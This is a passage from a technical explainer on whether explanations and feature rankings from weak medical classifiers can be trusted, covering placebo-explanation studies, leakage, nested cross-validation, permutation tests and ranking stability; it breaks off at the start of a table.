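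The researchers gave the analysts 500 orders under each of seven conditions. Two of the conditions used placebo explanations, which listed either randomly chosen features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp. "Revenue lost" in the table is the percentage of possible revenue that the analysts' mistakes would have cost the retailer.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Frauds caught | Orders passed on | Seconds per order |
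|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 9.5% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79 |
| Details and model score | 8.9% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51 |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 66 |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 58 |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56 |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62 |

The real explanations did not significantly improve the analysts' decisions, which were about as good with placebo explanations. The share of frauds caught varied a good deal between conditions, but each condition included only about 75 frauds.

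The analysts noticed the placebos. They reported being less confident in their decisions with placebo explanations than with real ones, and about as confident as with the score alone. They rated the available information as worse with placebos than with no explanation. But they didn't pass more orders to their senior colleagues. Real explanations raised the analysts' confidence without improving their decisions. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME.

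This is weak evidence that experts can recognise a bad explanation, and that recognising one may not change what they do. There were only three analysts, and they saw the placebos last, when they may already have learned to ignore explanations.

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, had more participants (159, mostly students) but no placebo. In the first experiment, participants judged whether a model had correctly classified people as earning over $50,000 a year. They were correct 59% of the time without SHAP values and 61% with them. A statistical test ruled out a difference of more than five percentage points.

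SHAP nevertheless changed how the participants reasoned. In a second experiment, on predicting which pupils would pass mathematics, 2 of 20 participants without SHAP values mentioned one pupil's absences, compared with 11 of 29 who saw a large SHAP value for absences. In written reflections on the first experiment, participants also treated an intuitive explanation as evidence that the prediction was correct. A plausible chart from a near-random model would encourage the same mistake.

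Neither study tested such a chart. Amarasinghe and colleagues attached false explanations to a working model, whereas the clinic has a true explanation of a model that doesn't work. Readers may well find the clinic's problem harder to detect. The seconds in a timestamp look like an absurd reason to suspect fraud, but a faithful explanation of a model fitted to noise lists whichever real features the model uses, and may do so consistently from patient to patient. A direct test would train one model on real labels and another on shuffled ones, show readers correct explanations of both, and ask which model they would trust. The husky experiment was a partial test because its explanations described a bad model, but that model had learned a pattern that people could see.

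A closer example comes from medical imaging, though it includes no measure of readers' decisions. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam discuss it in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), an essay also included in Oakden-Rayner's doctoral thesis (2022). They cite work by Adebayo and colleagues on heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. In that work, even untrained networks produced heatmaps that looked reassuring.

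### Explanation and validation in medicine

Ghassemi and colleagues argue that doctors should not use current explanation methods to judge individual predictions. A heatmap may show which region of a scan affected the output, but it can't show whether using that region was justified, which is what a doctor needs to know. Doctors therefore fall back on intuition and tend to assume that the model used the same feature they would have used. They also write that explanations "have no performance guarantees". An explanation can misdescribe the model, which adds a second possible error to the model's own.

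Ghassemi and colleagues recommend testing the model instead of relying on an explanation of it, as medicine does with drugs. Doctors prescribed acetaminophen (paracetamol) for more than a century while only partly understanding how it worked, because trials had shown that it was safe and effective. The equivalent for an AI system is validation in many different populations, with evidence that patients do better and that marginalised groups are not worse off. Ghassemi and colleagues also describe an investigation of racial bias in a health-care algorithm. Knowing fully how the algorithm worked did not reveal the bias, because the fault lay in what its designers had chosen to predict. Investigators found the bias by comparing inputs and outputs with what happened to patients, so they needed outcome data, as any test of accuracy does.

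They accept that developers and auditors can use explanations to find faults, as when heatmaps showed that a skin-cancer model was responding to surgeons' pen marks. This is compatible with the argument about labels, because the heatmaps gave investigators a reason to distrust the test data and examine it further, but did not replace a test.

*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) warns regulators against requiring after-the-fact explanations of opaque models. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) reports the view that clinicians care more about whether a system is accurate and validated than whether it can explain its outputs. Philosophers use the term reliabilism for the general idea that a reliable record can justify trust without an understanding of the mechanism. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* treats reliabilism as one of two challengers to explainable AI, alongside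 models simple enough to understand directly.

In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) defend interpretability against the philosopher Alex John London, who called a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models a "lethal prejudice" because errors can kill patients. They argue that a blanket preference for accuracy can be lethal too. An accurate prediction helps a patient only if a doctor interprets it properly and acts on it, and experts often reject algorithms they find opaque, even after seeing them perform well. A slightly less accurate model that doctors understand could therefore do more good. Hatherley and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who disputes that doctors must give up accuracy for an understandable model.

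This is a good reason not to choose a model on accuracy alone, but it doesn't make the clinic's chart reliable. Hatherley and colleagues compare models that all predict reasonably well, and they mainly defend models that people can understand directly. They largely agree with Ghassemi and colleagues that explanations added afterwards are approximations, often incomplete, and that they describe how a model reached its output without showing that the output is justified.

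*The crucial role of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) points out that performance figures alone can't guarantee fairness or reliability. According to *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* (2025), an explanation should let physicians reconstruct the factors behind an output and evaluate it, though existing methods are still somewhat unsatisfactory. These are reasons for doctors to want an explanation in addition to validation. But a doctor who knows that age drove a prediction still needs evidence that the model's use of age leads to correct predictions.

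Researchers often don't validate their models. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) report that fewer than 4% of machine learning studies in leading medical informatics journals test their models on data from outside the original source. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) describes people using after-the-fact explanations to restore confidence in models that may not work equally well in new settings or for all groups. Outside data can be hard to get, but the clinic already knows which of its past patients returned. It can set aside some past patients' records before training, then test whether its model predicts their outcomes better than chance.

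## Measuring whether the classifier beats chance

The clinic can check its model in five steps:

1. Choose a performance metric and the baseline that the model has to beat.
2. Separate the test cases from the training cases.
3. Select features and tune settings using the training cases only.
4. Score the model's predictions for the test cases.
5. Calculate how often a model that had learned nothing would score as high.

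Choosing the metric and settings before seeing the test scores prevents an analyst from picking whichever ones scored best by chance.

### Choosing a metric and a baseline

The baseline for accuracy is the share of the larger class, which *HD-EEG Based Classification of Motor-Imagery Related Activity* calls the maximum chance criterion. Many people use 50% for two classes, but this is right only when the classes are the same size. At the clinic, a model with 85% accuracy is less accurate than always predicting "no return", which is right 90% of the time. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on positive cases and the accuracy on negative cases, so always predicting the same class scores 50% regardless of class sizes.

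Other metrics have their own baselines. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Internal Validation and Interpretation of Models Predicting Surgery*, studied 905 emergency patients with knee injuries, 18% of whom had surgery within 90 days. Predicting "no surgery" for everyone would be 82% accurate, and the team did not rely on accuracy. They reported three other measures, shown here with the score a model would get on each if it ignored the patient's features.

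| Metric | No-information baseline | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.762 | 0.757 |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 0.18 | 0.430 | 0.443 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.148 | 0.125 | 0.123 |

Precision is the share of flagged patients who are positive. The area under the precision–recall curve is roughly the average precision as the model flags more and more patients, so its baseline is the share of positives, here 0.18. A score of 0.43 is more than twice that baseline, though it may look poor to a reader who compares it with 0.5. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. Predicting 18% for everybody gives $0.18\times0.82\approx0.148$, so the logistic regression's 0.125 is only about 15% better.

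A model can beat all these baselines and still predict no better than a single obvious feature. If age alone predicts readmission with an AUC of 0.60, and a model with 40 features including age also scores 0.60, there is no reason to interpret the other 39. The clinic should therefore also score a simple model that uses only age, sex and, if the data come from several hospitals, the site. Molnar and colleagues recommend starting with simple models and preferring a complex one only if the gain is significant and relevant.

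Kim, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Mental and Neurological Illnesses Based on Cerebellar Normative Features*, used MRI scans of the cerebellum to distinguish people with five conditions from people without a diagnosis. Scanners differ between hospitals, so if most patients came from one site and most controls from another, a classifier could score well by recognising the scanner. The team tried to prevent this and similar confounds by matching each patient with a control of the same sex, from the same site and of similar age. The best models for autism and schizophrenia had AUCs between 0.56 and 0.65, which were above chance. The models for bipolar disorder, mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's disease did not beat chance.

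The groups were only loosely matched on age: the participants with autism were 12.4 years old on average, and their controls were 16.0. If ages in both groups were normally distributed, age alone would give an AUC of about 0.66, as good as any of the cerebellar models. Kim and colleagues had adjusted the brain measurements for age, which should remove most of this advantage. Still, comparing an age-only model with one that also used the scans would show whether the scans added anything.

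### Keeping test data out of training

Leakage happens when training gives a model information that it would not have when predicting a new case. Training on the test cases is the obvious example, but most leaks are harder to notice.

If the clinic has plenty of data, it can set aside a random part before doing anything else and use that part only once, for the final score. Researchers with little data usually prefer cross-validation, which splits the cases into, say, ten groups (folds) and tests on each group after training on the other nine. This uses the data efficiently, but a common mistake is to choose the best features using all the cases and only then start the cross-validation. The choice of features then reflects the test labels, so the test cases are no longer new to the model.

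Nested cross-validation prevents this by running one cross-validation inside another:

1. Hold out one outer fold.
2. Split the remaining cases into inner folds, and use these to select features and tune settings.
3. Refit the model on all the remaining cases with the chosen features and settings.
4. Score it on the held-out fold.
5. Repeat for each outer fold and combine the scores.

The chosen features and settings may differ between outer folds, so the combined score measures the whole procedure for building a model. The clinic would run that procedure once more on all its data to get the final model.

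Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, tuned classifiers on random data with no difference between the classes. They chose the settings with the lowest cross-validated error and compared that error with the error on independent data. The cross-validated error was considerably too low, while nested cross-validation gave an almost unbiased estimate.

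Varma and Simon used datasets of one size. Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, varied the size from 20 to 1,000 cases. Each case had 50 features of pure noise, and the team selected some of these features before training a support vector machine or a logistic regression. When they developed the model on all the data before cross-validating it, accuracy was well above 50% and still too high with 1,000 cases. Nested cross-validation and a separate test set both gave about 50% at every size.

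Tuning inside the folds while selecting features outside them left most of the bias in place. Selecting features inside and tuning outside brought accuracy much closer to 50%. This result depends on the design, since cutting 50 features to ten gives selection many chances to pick features that separate the classes only by chance. A smaller demonstration used ten cases, two features and no feature selection. Over 1,000 runs, a support vector machine classified the two test cases with 81% accuracy when they were included in its training data and 50% when they were not.

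Vabalas and colleagues suspect that leakage has distorted published results. In 55 studies that used machine learning to identify autism, reported accuracy tended to fall as sample size rose, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and the logarithm of sample size. Proper validation should produce the opposite pattern, because models learn better from more data. Selective publication could also contribute, if researchers with small samples publish only when the accuracy is high.

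The same rule applies to routine data preparation. Hwang and colleagues calculated the averages and spreads for rescaling their features from the training folds alone, and fixed the model settings before running the analysis. They also used only information recorded during the emergency visit, which guards against a leak that cross-validation cannot detect. For example, the clinic's records might include a column for "old notes requested", which staff mostly fill in when a patient comes back. The column would predict readmission very well in both training and test folds, but it would be empty on the day a new patient leaves hospital.

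### How high a score can get by luck

Test scores vary widely when there are few test cases. *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* reports a classifier that was 61% accurate on all 268 people in a dataset. On random test sets of 20 people, its accuracy ranged from 35% to 95%, and it reached 70% or more in three out of ten of those sets. On test sets of 100, it ranged from 51% to 79%.

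For accuracy on a separate test set, the binomial distribution gives the probability of doing at least as well by luck. If a guess is right with probability $p_0$, the chance of getting at least $k$ of $n$ cases right is

$$P(X\ge k)=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_0^{\,i}(1-p_0)^{n-i}$$

With 40 test cases, half of them positive, $p_0$ is 0.5. The probability of getting at least 25 correct by guessing is 0.077, and for at least 26 it is 0.040. So the model needs at least 26 correct, or 65%, for a one-sided p-value below 0.05. An accuracy of 60% is compatible with guessing.

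Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, warned neuroscientists that a classifier can score above chance by luck. They generated 100 datasets of random numbers, divided each into two arbitrary classes, and ran three common types of classifier with ten-fold cross-validation. With fewer than 100 cases, accuracy sometimes reached 70%. Using five folds made little difference, and repeating the cross-validation up to 20 times hardly narrowed the spread of accuracies. Leaving out one case at a time widened it. The pattern was similar in real brain recordings from eight people, made before each experimental trial began, when there was nothing to decode.

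Combrisson and Jerbi also published a list of thresholds from the binomial formula. The list's heading calls them minimum accuracies, but a model has to exceed them, as Combrisson and Jerbi write elsewhere in the paper. The table shows some of these thresholds for two equal classes at the 5% level, along with the smallest number of correct answers that gives a p-value below 0.05.

| Test cases | Threshold to exceed | Correct answers needed |
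|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70.0% | 15 (75.0%) |
| 40 | 62.5% | 26 (65.0%) |
| 100 | 58.0% | 59 (59.0%) |
| 200 | 56.0% | 113 (56.5%) |
| 500 | 53.6% | 269 (53.8%) |

Combrisson and Jerbi attributed the high scores to small samples approximating randomness badly. Vabalas and colleagues blame leakage instead, because nested cross-validation averaged 50% in their simulations even with very small samples. But they too found that individual scores varied widely in small samples. Nested cross-validation stops leakage from raising the average score but doesn't remove this variation, so an analyst with 40 cases still needs a significance test.

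The threshold also rises with the number of classifiers tested. In *HD-EEG Based Classification of Motor-Imagery Related Activity*, each classifier sorted 300 trials into two equal classes. A single classifier needed 167 correct answers to be significant at the 5% level. The researchers tested 14 combinations of conditions and features, so they divided the 5% level by 14, which raised the requirement to 175.

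AUC has a similar test. With $n_1$ positive and $n_0$ negative cases, there are $n_1n_0$ pairs to put in order. The number of pairs in the right order is the Mann–Whitney statistic, whose variance under chance is $n_1n_0(n_1+n_0+1)/12$. Dividing by the number of pairs turns this count into the AUC, with a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE}_0=\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1n_0}}$$

With 50 cases in each class, the standard error of the AUC is 0.058, so an AUC of 0.55 is less than one standard error above chance. A model with no predictive ability would score at least that high about 19% of the time. With 500 cases in each class, the standard error is 0.018, and the same AUC is 2.7 standard errors above chance (p ≈ 0.003).

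The standard error depends mostly on the size of the smaller class. If the clinic tests its model on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom returned, the standard error is 0.030, much larger than if the 1,000 were divided equally. The clinic's AUC of 0.52 is well within one standard error of 0.5. It would need about 6,300 test patients for an AUC of 0.52 to be significant at the one-sided 5% level, and it would still have to decide whether so small a margin justifies a chart.

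### The label-permutation test

The binomial and AUC formulas assume that a single model makes predictions for independent cases. Cross-validation breaks this assumption because it uses several models with overlapping training sets, and each case helps train the models that predict the others. *EMFE* (2026), a study of malaria-infected blood cells, rejects a t-test across folds for this reason.

Significance tests on cross-validated accuracy can be too strict or too lenient. *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging* applied a binomial test to cross-validated scores from 1,000 simulated datasets with no signal. About 50 should have been significant at the 5% level, but none were. The researchers then tested each block of data ten times in different pairings. Counting every repeat as a new case greatly overstated significance, although the average accuracy was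 still 50%.

A label-permutation test replaces the formula with a simulation of chance:

1. Run the whole procedure on the real labels and record the score, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the labels among the cases, leaving the features as they are.
3. Run the whole procedure again on the shuffled labels, including feature selection and tuning, and record the score.
4. Repeat the second and third steps $B$ times, giving scores $T_1,\dots,T_B$.
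5. Calculate the p-value:

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b:T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{1+B}$$

Shuffling the labels breaks any link between them and the features but keeps the sample size, the class sizes and the correlations among the features. If there was no link, the real labelling is as likely as any shuffled one, so its score is equally likely to have any rank among theirs. The formula therefore counts the real labelling as one of the arrangements by adding one to both the top and the bottom. If the clinic runs 999 shuffles and 29 of them score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is (29 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.03.

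The number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be. *Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity using motion-corrected QSM MRI* (2026) used 200, so its smallest possible p-value was 1/201, or about 0.005. *Spectral and Directed Connectivity EEG Markers for Classifying Alzheimer's Disease* used 1,000. Both studies repeated the full nested cross-validation for every shuffle, which can take a lot of computing time.

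Combrisson and Jerbi found that, on their random data, 10,000 shuffles gave thresholds close to those from the binomial formula, though slightly stricter in small samples. They recommend checking the formula against a permutation test on at least part of the data, and cite evidence that the formula can be significantly wrong with fewer than 100 cases. *Machine learning and EEG can classify passive viewing of discrete categories* therefore treats 100 cases as the minimum for using the binomial threshold.

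When there is a separate test set, a version that takes less computation is enough. The analyst keeps the model's predictions fixed and shuffles only the test labels. The model doesn't need to be retrained for each shuffle because it never saw those labels in training. *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding* (2026) used this method to test a classifier that tried to work out from brain signals which of ten digits a person was silently saying. The classifier was right in 22.6% of 1,000 test cases, when guessing would give 10%. Based on 100,000 shuffles of the test labels, any accuracy of 12.3% or more would be significant at the 1% level.

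With cross-validation, a permutation test can give too many false positives if it doesn't repeat the training for every shuffle. Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, simulated datasets of 40 people with no real difference between the groups, tried eight ways of building a model, and reported the best. Shuffling labels only after choosing the best model gave false positives 24% of the time at a nominal 5% level. Repeating the whole search for every shuffle reduced this to 4%. These rates are approximate because each comes from only 25 to 30 simulated datasets, but the AUC scores explain the gap. The top 5% of shuffled datasets had AUCs of about 0.72 or more when the search was repeated, compared with 0.67 or more when the chosen model was fixed. The best of eight models tested on 40 people can therefore reach an AUC of 0.70 by chance.

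*EMFE* took this kind of shortcut to reduce the computation needed for 1,000 shuffles. For the shuffled labels, it held the settings at those chosen most often in the main analysis and used five folds instead of the main analysis's 20. This is harmless if the real score is far above every shuffled one, but it could mislead in a borderline case.

Repeating every step for each shuffle also keeps the p-value valid if the analyst has wrongly selected features on the full dataset, because the mistake inflates the shuffled scores in the same way as the real one. The real score is still too high to quote. The test does not protect against the "old notes requested" column, because shuffling the labels breaks the column's link with readmission, and the real score would be far above the shuffled ones. The same is true of age, sex and site, so a permutation test cannot replace the comparison with a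 simple model.

### Several records from one person

Datasets often contain many records from the same person, such as repeated hospital stays or weeks of readings from a wristband. If some of a person's records are in the training data and others in the test data, a model can score well by recognising the person. Alve cites work by Saeb and colleagues showing that this can make the error look far smaller than it is. Putting all of a person's records in the same fold prevents this. Hwang and colleagues avoided the problem by using only each patient's first visit.

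The significance test must also treat people, rather than records, as the independent units. Alve simulated 20 to 80 people with 8 to 30 records each and no real effect, keeping each person's records in one fold in every analysis. Testing the AUC as though the records were independent still gave false positives in 70–80% of the simulations, and adding more people didn't help. Averaging each person's predictions and then resampling people reduced the rate to 10–17%. A permutation test that gave all of a person's records the same shuffled label had a false positive rate between 2.5% and 10%, which is compatible with the intended 5% given the small number of simulations.

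One of Alve's real datasets has 1,938 records of smartphone use from 38 students, seven of whom had symptoms of depression. The AUC was 0.636. The formula for the standard error of an AUC gives 0.12 for 7 positive and 31 negative cases, so this score is only about one standard error above chance. Assuming the records are divided between the classes in the same proportion as the students, treating them as separate cases would shrink the standard error to about 0.017, and the same AUC would appear to be eight standard errors above chance. Alve's permutation test gave a p-value of 0.17. In a second dataset, with wristband data from 55 people, the AUC was 0.928 and the p-value was 0.005. The result was still significant after Alve left out the patients who had been in hospital, whose movements might have differed because of where they were.

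If the data are grouped in other ways, such as by site, family or matched pair, the analyst should shuffle labels only within each group.

### Scores below chance

Cross-validated scores sometimes fall well below chance, usually because of the cross-validation itself rather than because the model has learned the opposite of the truth. Suppose there are 20 cases, ten of them positive, and each is left out in turn. The share of positives among the 19 training cases is 47% (9 of 19) when the left-out case is positive and 53% (10 of 19) when it is negative. A model with nothing to learn from the features predicts roughly the average of its training labels, so it gives every positive case a slightly lower score than every negative one, which results in an AUC of 0.

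*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) measured the effect on random data. Logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.23, where a fair evaluation would give 0.5. Random forests averaged 0.48, because their predictions stray further from the training average. The bias disappears if every training set has the same share of positives. Analysts can do this with larger folds that have identical class shares or, when the numbers don't divide evenly, by leaving out one case and also removing a case of the opposite class from the training set. On 49 public datasets, removing the extra case raised the median AUC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81, so the bias can also hide real signal.

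The same bias can also distort a permutation test, because it affects the scores on shuffled labels, which may centre on 0.23 instead of 0.5. With the spread that Austin and colleagues found, an AUC of 0.5 on the real labels would then lie about two standard deviations above the shuffled average and could appear significant. If the shuffled scores centre far from the baseline, the analyst should fix the cross-validation before interpreting the p-value.

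A classifier can score below chance on a small sample even when the classes are the same size. *Classification Based Hypothesis Testing in Neuroscience* (2016), a researcher's blog post on a paper of that name by Jamalabadi and colleagues, gives an example with 12 cases in each of two nearly identical classes. If the test cases from one class happen to fall slightly above that class's average, the remaining training cases must fall slightly below it. In one fold, this reversed the order of the two class averages, and the classifier got one of eight test cases right. The post advises treating such scores as poor performance and looking for errors, especially if accuracy is below about 45% when chance is 50%. When a reader got about 30% accuracy with real labels and 50% with shuffled ones, the blogger replied that something was probably mislabelled or had gone wrong in the processing.

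Reversing a model's predictions is not a legitimate way to fix a score below 0.5. In *Predicting malaria outbreaks from sea surface temperature variability*, some models scored below 0.5 on test data but well above it on training data. The researchers interpreted the low scores as an absence of skill, because nobody could have known to reverse the predictions before seeing the outcomes.

### What a failed test means

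A classifier may fail to beat chance even when there is a real signal, especially in a small sample. In Alve's simulations with a real effect of fixed size, the permutation test detected the effect in 25% of datasets with 20 people and 92.5% of datasets with 80. Kim and colleagues had 317 people with autism but only 116 with Alzheimer's disease. An AUC of 0.56 would be about 2.6 standard errors above chance in the larger group but only 1.6 in the smaller one. The negative result for Alzheimer's disease is therefore weak evidence that the cerebellum is unaffected.

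Accuracy is also insensitive to small effects, because it counts a near miss and a gross error alike. In simulations, Goeman and co-authors compared tests based on accuracy with statistical tests designed to detect group differences, and the accuracy tests often had less power. A researcher who only wants to know whether patients and controls differ should use a group-difference test. The clinic, however, wants to interpret a particular model, and a significant difference between two groups of patients would not show that the model had learned that difference.

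## When a weak model's ranking can still be trusted

A classifier that predicts poorly, but better than chance, can still rank its features correctly. Prediction is difficult when the data leave out most of what determines the outcome. Ranking the features only requires estimating each effect precisely enough to tell it apart from the next one, and the estimates become more precise with more cases.

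Suppose an outcome depends on three independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Their true coefficients are 0.12, 0.06 and 0.03, and the rest of the outcome is random noise with variance 1. The share of the variance that the features explain is

$$R^2=\frac{0.12^2+0.06^2+0.03^2}{1+0.12^2+0.06^2+0.03^2}\approx 0.019$$

or about 2%. If an analyst split the outcome at its median to make two classes, even a model with exactly the right coefficients would have an AUC of only about 0.56.

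A linear regression on $n$ cases estimates each coefficient with a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The table compares a small sample with a large one.

| | 200 cases | 50,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of each coefficient | 0.07 | 0.0045 |
| Gap between the second and third coefficients, in standard errors of the difference | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Chance of ranking all three correctly | about 1 in 3 | almost certain |
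| Average $R^2$ on new cases | 0.3% | 1.9% |

Random guessing would rank the three features correctly one time in six, so a ranking from 200 cases is only a little better than a guess. With 50,000 cases, the model still predicts poorly, but it ranks the features correctly. Splitting the outcome into two classes would make the standard errors about a quarter larger, but they would still be small enough to keep the order clear.

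Even when small effects are ranked correctly, their importance shares can make them look large. The first feature would get 57% of the total SHAP importance, although it explains only 1.4% of the variance in the outcome.

### Why a model predicts badly

A model may predict badly because it had too few training cases, because important predictors are missing or badly measured, or because it is the wrong kind of model. These causes have different effects on the ranking. Chen, Ooi and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, give a formula that helps to separate them. If the outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus noise $\varepsilon$, a linear model's expected squared error on new cases is

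$$\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\Delta w^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(X)\,\Delta w\bigr]$$

Here $\Delta w$ is the difference between the true and fitted coefficients, and $\mathrm{Cov}(X)$ is the covariance matrix of the features. The noise term covers what the recorded features can't explain. The coefficient term comes from errors in the fitted coefficients, which shrink as the sample grows. In the example, the noise term is 1 for both samples, while the coefficient term is about 0.015 with 200 cases and 0.00006 with 50,000. Nearly all the error in the model fitted to 50,000 cases is noise, which doesn't affect the ranking.

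Missing predictors are harmless in this way only if they are unrelated to the recorded ones. Suppose the first feature was never recorded and has a correlation of 0.5 with the third. The third feature's fitted coefficient then approaches $0.03+0.5\times0.12=0.09$, above the second feature's 0.06. The new order is correct for how well the recorded features predict but wrong for their own effects, and collecting more cases only makes the wrong order look more certain.

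Measurement error can also change the order in a way that more data won't correct. If the error in recording the first feature has four times the variance of the feature itself, and the analyst rescales the recorded values to variance 1, the feature's coefficient approaches 0.054 as the sample grows. The feature with the largest effect would then rank second in any large sample.

Poor measurement and small samples often occur together, as in brain imaging. Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025), in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, predicted people's cognitive scores from the connections between their brain regions. Longer scans measure these connections with less noise. With 200 people and 14-minute scans, predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.33. Increasing the sample to 700 people raised the correlation to 0.45, while lengthening the scans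 to 58 minutes instead raised it to 0.40. So both the small sample and the noisy measurements had limited the model's accuracy.

Missing predictor values have some of the same effect as a smaller sample. In the simulations in *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations* (2026), some clinical models needed up to twice the usual minimum number of cases when values were missing. As a rough correction, the paper suggests dividing the minimum by the share of values present. A study that needs 1,000 patients with complete records would then need 1,250 if a fifth of the values were missing.

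An unsuitable model can miss a strong effect no matter how much data it is trained on. If the youngest and oldest patients are both at high risk of readmission, a model that fits a straight line to age may give age a coefficient near zero. Significance tests on the importance scores would not fix this. *AICO* (2025), which presents such tests, warns that they are conditional on the fitted model, so the model's limitations can carry over to the results.

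*Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data* (Lee, Baruzzo and colleagues, 2024) suggests training a model on smaller and smaller parts of the data to find out whether it has enough cases. If small cuts don't change performance, the features are probably the weakness. In the three-feature example, cutting 50,000 cases to 25,000 has no visible effect on the error, but cutting 200 to 100 raises it from 1.015 to 1.032, which is worse than the 1.019 from always predicting the average.

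Missing predictors and an unsuitable model can produce the same result on this check, so the analyst should also try a more flexible model. Performance also stays flat when there is no signal at all, so the model must first beat chance.

Performance can also level off before the ranking stabilizes. With 2,000 cases, the three-feature model achieves 92% of its maximum possible $R^2$, so more data would hardly improve its predictions. But it still ranks the second and third features in the wrong order about one time in six.

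### Measuring the stability of a ranking

Stability is how closely importance rankings agree when an analyst refits the model on different samples of the data. In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) call stability a prerequisite for reliability, which they define as agreement with the truth. They measure stability because the true ranking is rarely known.

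Suppose the clinic fits its model to two samples of patients. One model ranks age first, then number of medicines, blood pressure and kidney function. The other ranks number of medicines first, then age, kidney function and blood pressure. The table shows four ways to compare the two rankings.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity of the top three | Features on both lists, divided by features on either list | 2/4 = 0.50 |
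| Average overlap of the top three | Share in common among the top one, top two and top three, averaged | (0 + 1 + 2/3)/3 = 0.56 |
| Kendall distance | Share of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| Spearman correlation | Correlation between the two sets of ranks | 0.60 |

When two rankings are identical, Kendall distance is 0 and the other three measures are 1. Jaccard similarity ignores order within the top three, and average overlap gives extra weight to the top places. Liu and Udell used a version of Kendall distance that also penalises disagreements near the top more heavily.

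Other measures compare the scores instead of the ranks. The intraclass correlation, used in the brain-imaging studies described below, is close to 1 when two models give each feature nearly the same score and near 0 when the scores are unrelated. *A feature-stable and explainable machine learning framework for trustworthy decision-making* (2026) uses the average relative change in the ten highest scores as up to 30% of the data values are removed. This tests sensitivity to incomplete records, not to the choice of patients.

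These figures need to be compared with chance. Two random top-three lists drawn from ten features share 0.9 features on average, so one shared feature is no evidence of stability.

The samples should also be independent. Any two training sets in ten-fold cross-validation share eight of their nine folds. If an analyst fits a linear model to independent noise features, the coefficients from two such training sets correlate at about 0.89, because both models fit mostly the same noise. Tian and Zalesky (2021), in *Machine learning prediction of cognition from functional connectivity*, confirmed on brain scans that comparing cross-validation folds exaggerates reliability. They recommend dividing the participants into two halves and training a model on each. This test is stricter, though it may understate the stability of a model trained on everyone.

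Bootstrap samples, which analysts draw at random from the same dataset with repeats allowed, have a milder form of the problem. For noise features in a linear model, the coefficients from two bootstrap samples have a correlation of about $q/(1+q)$, where $q$ is the size of each sample as a fraction of the dataset. The correlation is 0.5 for full-sized samples and 0.09 for samples a tenth as large. Liu and Udell lowered accuracy by drawing smaller bootstrap samples, so some of the fall in stability they found would have occurred even if the features had carried no signal.

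### Removing cases and removing features

Lee and colleagues tested whether the effect of low performance on a feature ranking depends on why performance is low. They trained random forests, made them worse by removing either cases or features, and compared the new rankings with the original ones.

They began with three synthetic datasets of 10,000 cases and 20 independent features. The features had coefficients in the proportions 1 to 20, and a case was positive if the weighted sum of its features passed a threshold. The share of positives was about a quarter, a half or three quarters, depending on the dataset. They removed cases by repeatedly halving the sample, with smaller steps where the AUC fell quickly, and removed features from most to least important. For each version of the data, they averaged the AUC and the importance scores over 100 bootstrap samples.

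Removing cases changed the rankings slowly while the AUC was above about 0.8, then quickly as it fell further. Removing features hardly changed the order of the remaining ones, even with an AUC between 0.6 and 0.7. In one dataset, a forest trained on only ten cases had an AUC of 0.68, and its importance scores varied so much that features with neighbouring ranks were hard to tell apart. A forest trained on only ten features had a lower AUC, 0.62, but its scores still separated neighbouring features clearly.

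Lee and colleagues explain the difference with a probability argument for features that are either 0 or 1. To learn that one feature matters more than another, a model needs cases in which the choice between them decides the label. It needs at least one decisive case with only the first feature present and one with only the second. If there are $d$ cases in which the rest of the features leave the label undecided, the probability of having both kinds is

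$$1-2\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^d+\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^d$$

This is 12.5% for two such cases and 89% for ten. Removing cases from the dataset reduces $d$. They argue that leaving other features unrecorded makes prediction worse but doesn't change how many decisive cases the sample contains.

The synthetic data were favourable to this argument because the features were independent and the labels had no noise. Results on six real medical datasets were mixed.

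| Dataset | Patients | Ranking changed less after removing | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
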